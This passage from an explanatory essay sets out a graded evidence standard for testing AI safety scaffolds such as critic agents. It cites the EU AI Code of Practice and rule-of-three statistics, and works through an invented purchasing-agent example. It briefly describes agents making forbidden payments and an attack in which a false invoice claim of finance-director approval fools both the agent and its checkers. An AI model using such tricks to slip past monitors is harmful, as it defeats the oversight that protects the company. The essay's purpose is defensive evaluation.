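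The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more detailed. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the European Commission accepts its safety chapter as a way for providers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, commits signatories to:

- test models with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those they expect people to use
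- test safeguards, including against attacks, as thoroughly as their case for releasing the model depends on them
- bring in independent evaluators, with limited exceptions
- name the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold
- update their report if the justification weakens, for example because the model gains new tools, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models

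The chapter also requires rigorous testing. Its examples include large samples, controls for confounding variables, and repeated tests that vary individual parts, such as the strength of a safeguard. However, it doesn't require budget-matched controls or proof that a safeguard works for the reason its inventor gives.

These commitments matter more now that the EU can enforce the law behind them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the EU AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information on 24 August. But the lead drafters of the safety chapter assumed that these obligations would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They usually would not cover a small firm that adds a critic to another company's model. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk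 AI systems could cover some of these products, but a recent law postponed the main rules, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Even the companies that the chapter covers have a lot of freedom in how they evaluate biological risk and report the results. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that providers' evaluations are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and report formats. GovAI adds that this makes it harder to tell whether safeguards remain effective after release.

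### Three decisions that need different evidence

A company can use a scaffold as an inexpensive extra precaution with little evidence that it works. It needs a plausible reason to expect a benefit, a quick check for side effects and an easy way to switch the scaffold off. The check matters because even a sensible precaution can do harm, as when Gringras's critic made models less willing to name a person whom the passage clearly identified. The company must also keep its other safeguards, because a critic that replaces a human reviewer is no longer an extra precaution.

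A safety argument that relies on the scaffold needs more evidence, because people will then take risks they would otherwise avoid. For example, a company might argue that its agent can make payments without human approval because the critic catches nearly all forbidden payments. The company then needs a good estimate of how often the whole system fails under the conditions in which people will use it.

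The company can make that argument without knowing why the critic works. An unexplained effect of the whole package is enough if the package stays the same, its real use resembles the test, and the argument doesn't credit any part separately. Even if Tribunal's benefit comes entirely from extra samples, the company still gets it as long as it keeps running Tribunal.

Crediting the named mechanism requires the most evidence. To say that Tribunal works because of its judges, researchers must show that the package works and that it works better than the same amount of checking without the judges. Showing only that the package works doesn't justify dropping part of it, recommending the idea to others or expecting it to work with a different model.

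Some safety arguments rest on an unstated assumption about how a scaffold works. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment in 1% of risky cases, and a critic misses 10% of forbidden payments in a general test. Multiplying these rates gives a combined failure rate of 0.1%, but this assumes the critic will also miss 10% of this agent's attempts. If the critic runs on the same model as the agent, it may overlook the same rules. If it misses 60% of the agent's attempts, the combined rate is 0.6%. The company can avoid this mistake by testing the agent and critic together.

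### Zero failures and the rule of three

When failures are rare, a test may find none at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if a scaffold has no failures in 3,000 independent runs, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. To lower that limit to one in a million, a developer would need three million runs without a failure.

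One failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 0.16% for 3,000 runs. The developer can fix the cause and try again, but the earlier runs no longer count because they tested a different system. Getting back to 0.1% takes another 3,000 runs without a failure, preferably on new tasks, since the fix may work only on the case that failed.

The runs also have to be independent. If a developer runs 300 tasks ten times each, and the task alone determines whether the system fails, the 3,000 runs count as only 300 independent ones, and the limit is 1%. The limit also rises if the grader misses failures. If the grader detects only 80% of them, the limit for 3,000 independent runs is 3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.8), or 0.125%.

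The limit applies only to the tested conditions, including the model version, scaffold and mix of tasks. It is a poor guide to the risk from attackers, who don't choose requests at random. If one wording in 100,000 gets past the critic, 3,000 random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

A result with no failures also can't show that the scaffold prevented any, because the agent might not have failed without it. To credit the scaffold, researchers have to run the agent without it on the same tasks, which must be hard enough that the agent alone sometimes fails.

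### A graded standard

The table combines the psychotherapy criteria, the AI guidance and the experiments described earlier into one standard. No official body has adopted this standard.

| Requirement | Use as a cheap precaution | Credit in a safety argument | Credit for the named mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed package | Record the model, prompts and scaffold version | Test exactly the version that people will use | Also publish enough detail for others to rebuild it |
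| Budget-matched control | Not needed | Needed to justify the cost, but not to show that the package works | Needed |
| Component test | Not needed | Needed only if the argument credits a part separately | Needed, with a placebo where possible |
| Independent replication | Not needed | An outside team repeats the main test on new tasks | Outside teams repeat the component test on several models |
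| Per-configuration testing | Quick check in each configuration | Full test in each configuration | Full test in a range of configurations, to show how far the claim extends |
| Harms measured | Quick check for wrong refusals and unfinished tasks | Full measurement, including under attack | Same, for every version compared |
| Retesting after model changes | Repeat the quick check | Repeat the full test before relying on the new version | Repeat the component test before applying the claim to the new model |

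Official guidance supports most of the rows. The EU chapter and the AI Security Institute both call for outside evidence and reassessment, and the chapter's rule about matching the expected scaffold supports per-configuration testing. Rosen and Davison's objection is the main reason for the component test. The budget-matched control comes from research on debate and voting.

Researchers often omit basic details when recording the package. Gringras cites an audit of 4,766 papers on language model evaluations in which only 18.4% gave an explicit evaluation date. Without a date or an exact version number, readers can't tell which model a result applies to.

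The standard doesn't combine the results into one safety score. Gringras estimated the reliability of such a score across four benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. A single score could also hide an increase in one harm behind a decrease in another.

### Applying the standard to a critic agent

Suppose a company wants to use Tribunal in its purchasing software. It tests four versions of its agent on 2,000 risky tasks, where a rule forbids the payment, and 2,000 legitimate tasks. The version with plain checks asks three copies of the model whether the payment follows company policy, without telling them to act as judges. In the sham version, the judges review the details of a different payment. The results are invented.

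| Version | Forbidden payments made | Legitimate payments left unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 80 (4.0%) | 100 (5.0%) |
| Agent with Tribunal | 20 (1.0%) | 180 (9.0%) |
| Agent with three plain checks and a vote | 22 (1.1%) | 120 (6.0%) |
| Agent with sham Tribunal | 78 (3.9%) | 176 (8.8%) |

Tribunal reduces forbidden payments by 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of at most about 1 point. The sham version blocks nearly as many legitimate payments as Tribunal but stops almost no forbidden ones, so the reduction depends on reviewing the right payment.

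The judge personas don't seem to improve safety, and they seem to get in the way of legitimate payments. Tribunal let through only two fewer forbidden payments than the plain checks did, a difference of 0.1 points (95% confidence interval about −0.5 to +0.7). This doesn't prove that the two are equally safe. Tribunal also left 60 more legitimate payments unfinished, which is more than chance would explain.

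These percentages can mislead if risky payments are rare. If one payment in 100 is risky, then in 10,000 payments Tribunal would prevent about 3 forbidden payments and leave an extra 396 legitimate ones unfinished. The plain checks would prevent almost as many forbidden payments and leave only 99 extra legitimate ones unfinished. Either scaffold might be worthwhile if a forbidden payment could bankrupt the company, but neither is if the money can be recovered with an hour of paperwork.

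As a precaution, the company should choose the plain checks. Once an outside team has repeated the test on new tasks, the company could claim in a safety argument that the checks prevent roughly three-quarters of forbidden payments. Attackers should also have a chance to defeat the checks, for example by falsely writing on an invoice that the finance director has approved it. The agent and the checkers would both read that sentence, so it might fool them all.

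Even then, the evidence wouldn't justify removing human approval for large payments. With the plain checks, the agent still made a forbidden payment in 1.1% of the risky tasks, and the true rate could be higher. If the company needs a rate below 0.1%, it has to improve the system before more testing will help. If it switches to a new model in the spring, it has to run the test again before relying on these figures.

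### Objections to the standard

The first concern is cost. Testing the four versions takes 16,000 runs, which cost $1,600 at 10 cents each or $320,000 at $20 each. A company can spend much less by running only the tests its decision requires. One that wants a precaution can skip nearly all of these runs, and one that needs a safety argument can drop the sham version. The EU chapter also lets smaller companies report in less detail. But a company that can't afford to test a scaffold meant to replace a human check should keep the human check.

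Testing also takes time, and developers replace models every few months. Under the EU chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Automated tests can be much faster for ordinary scaffolds, because the company can rerun them whenever the model changes. Tests by outside teams and attackers are harder to speed up. During those tests, the company can keep the old model or use the new one with its other safeguards in place.

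A checklist can give false reassurance, because a company could fill in all seven rows of the table with easy tasks and a lenient grader, or keep adjusting its critic until it passes. Keeping the final tasks secret from the people who tune the critic makes this harder. Publishing examples helps too, and the EU chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Neither measure fixes a poor test, so a company should also identify the weakest evidence in its safety argument so that readers know where to look first.

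The most serious objection is that people could be harmed while a useful safeguard waits for approval. If the company in the example makes 10,000 payments a week, waiting ten weeks to switch on the plain checks would allow about 29 forbidden payments that the checks would have stopped. This is a good reason to require so little evidence for precautions. The company should switch the checks on now and keep human approval until the full test is finished.

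If the possible harm is minor, the company can start by switching the checks on for a randomly chosen half of its payments. That protects some payments immediately and gives a fair comparison with the rest. Comparing customers who chose the checks with those who didn't would be less reliable, because careful customers may be more likely to choose them. Chambless and Hollon similarly warn that conclusions about therapy must remain tentative when they rest on statistical adjustment alone.
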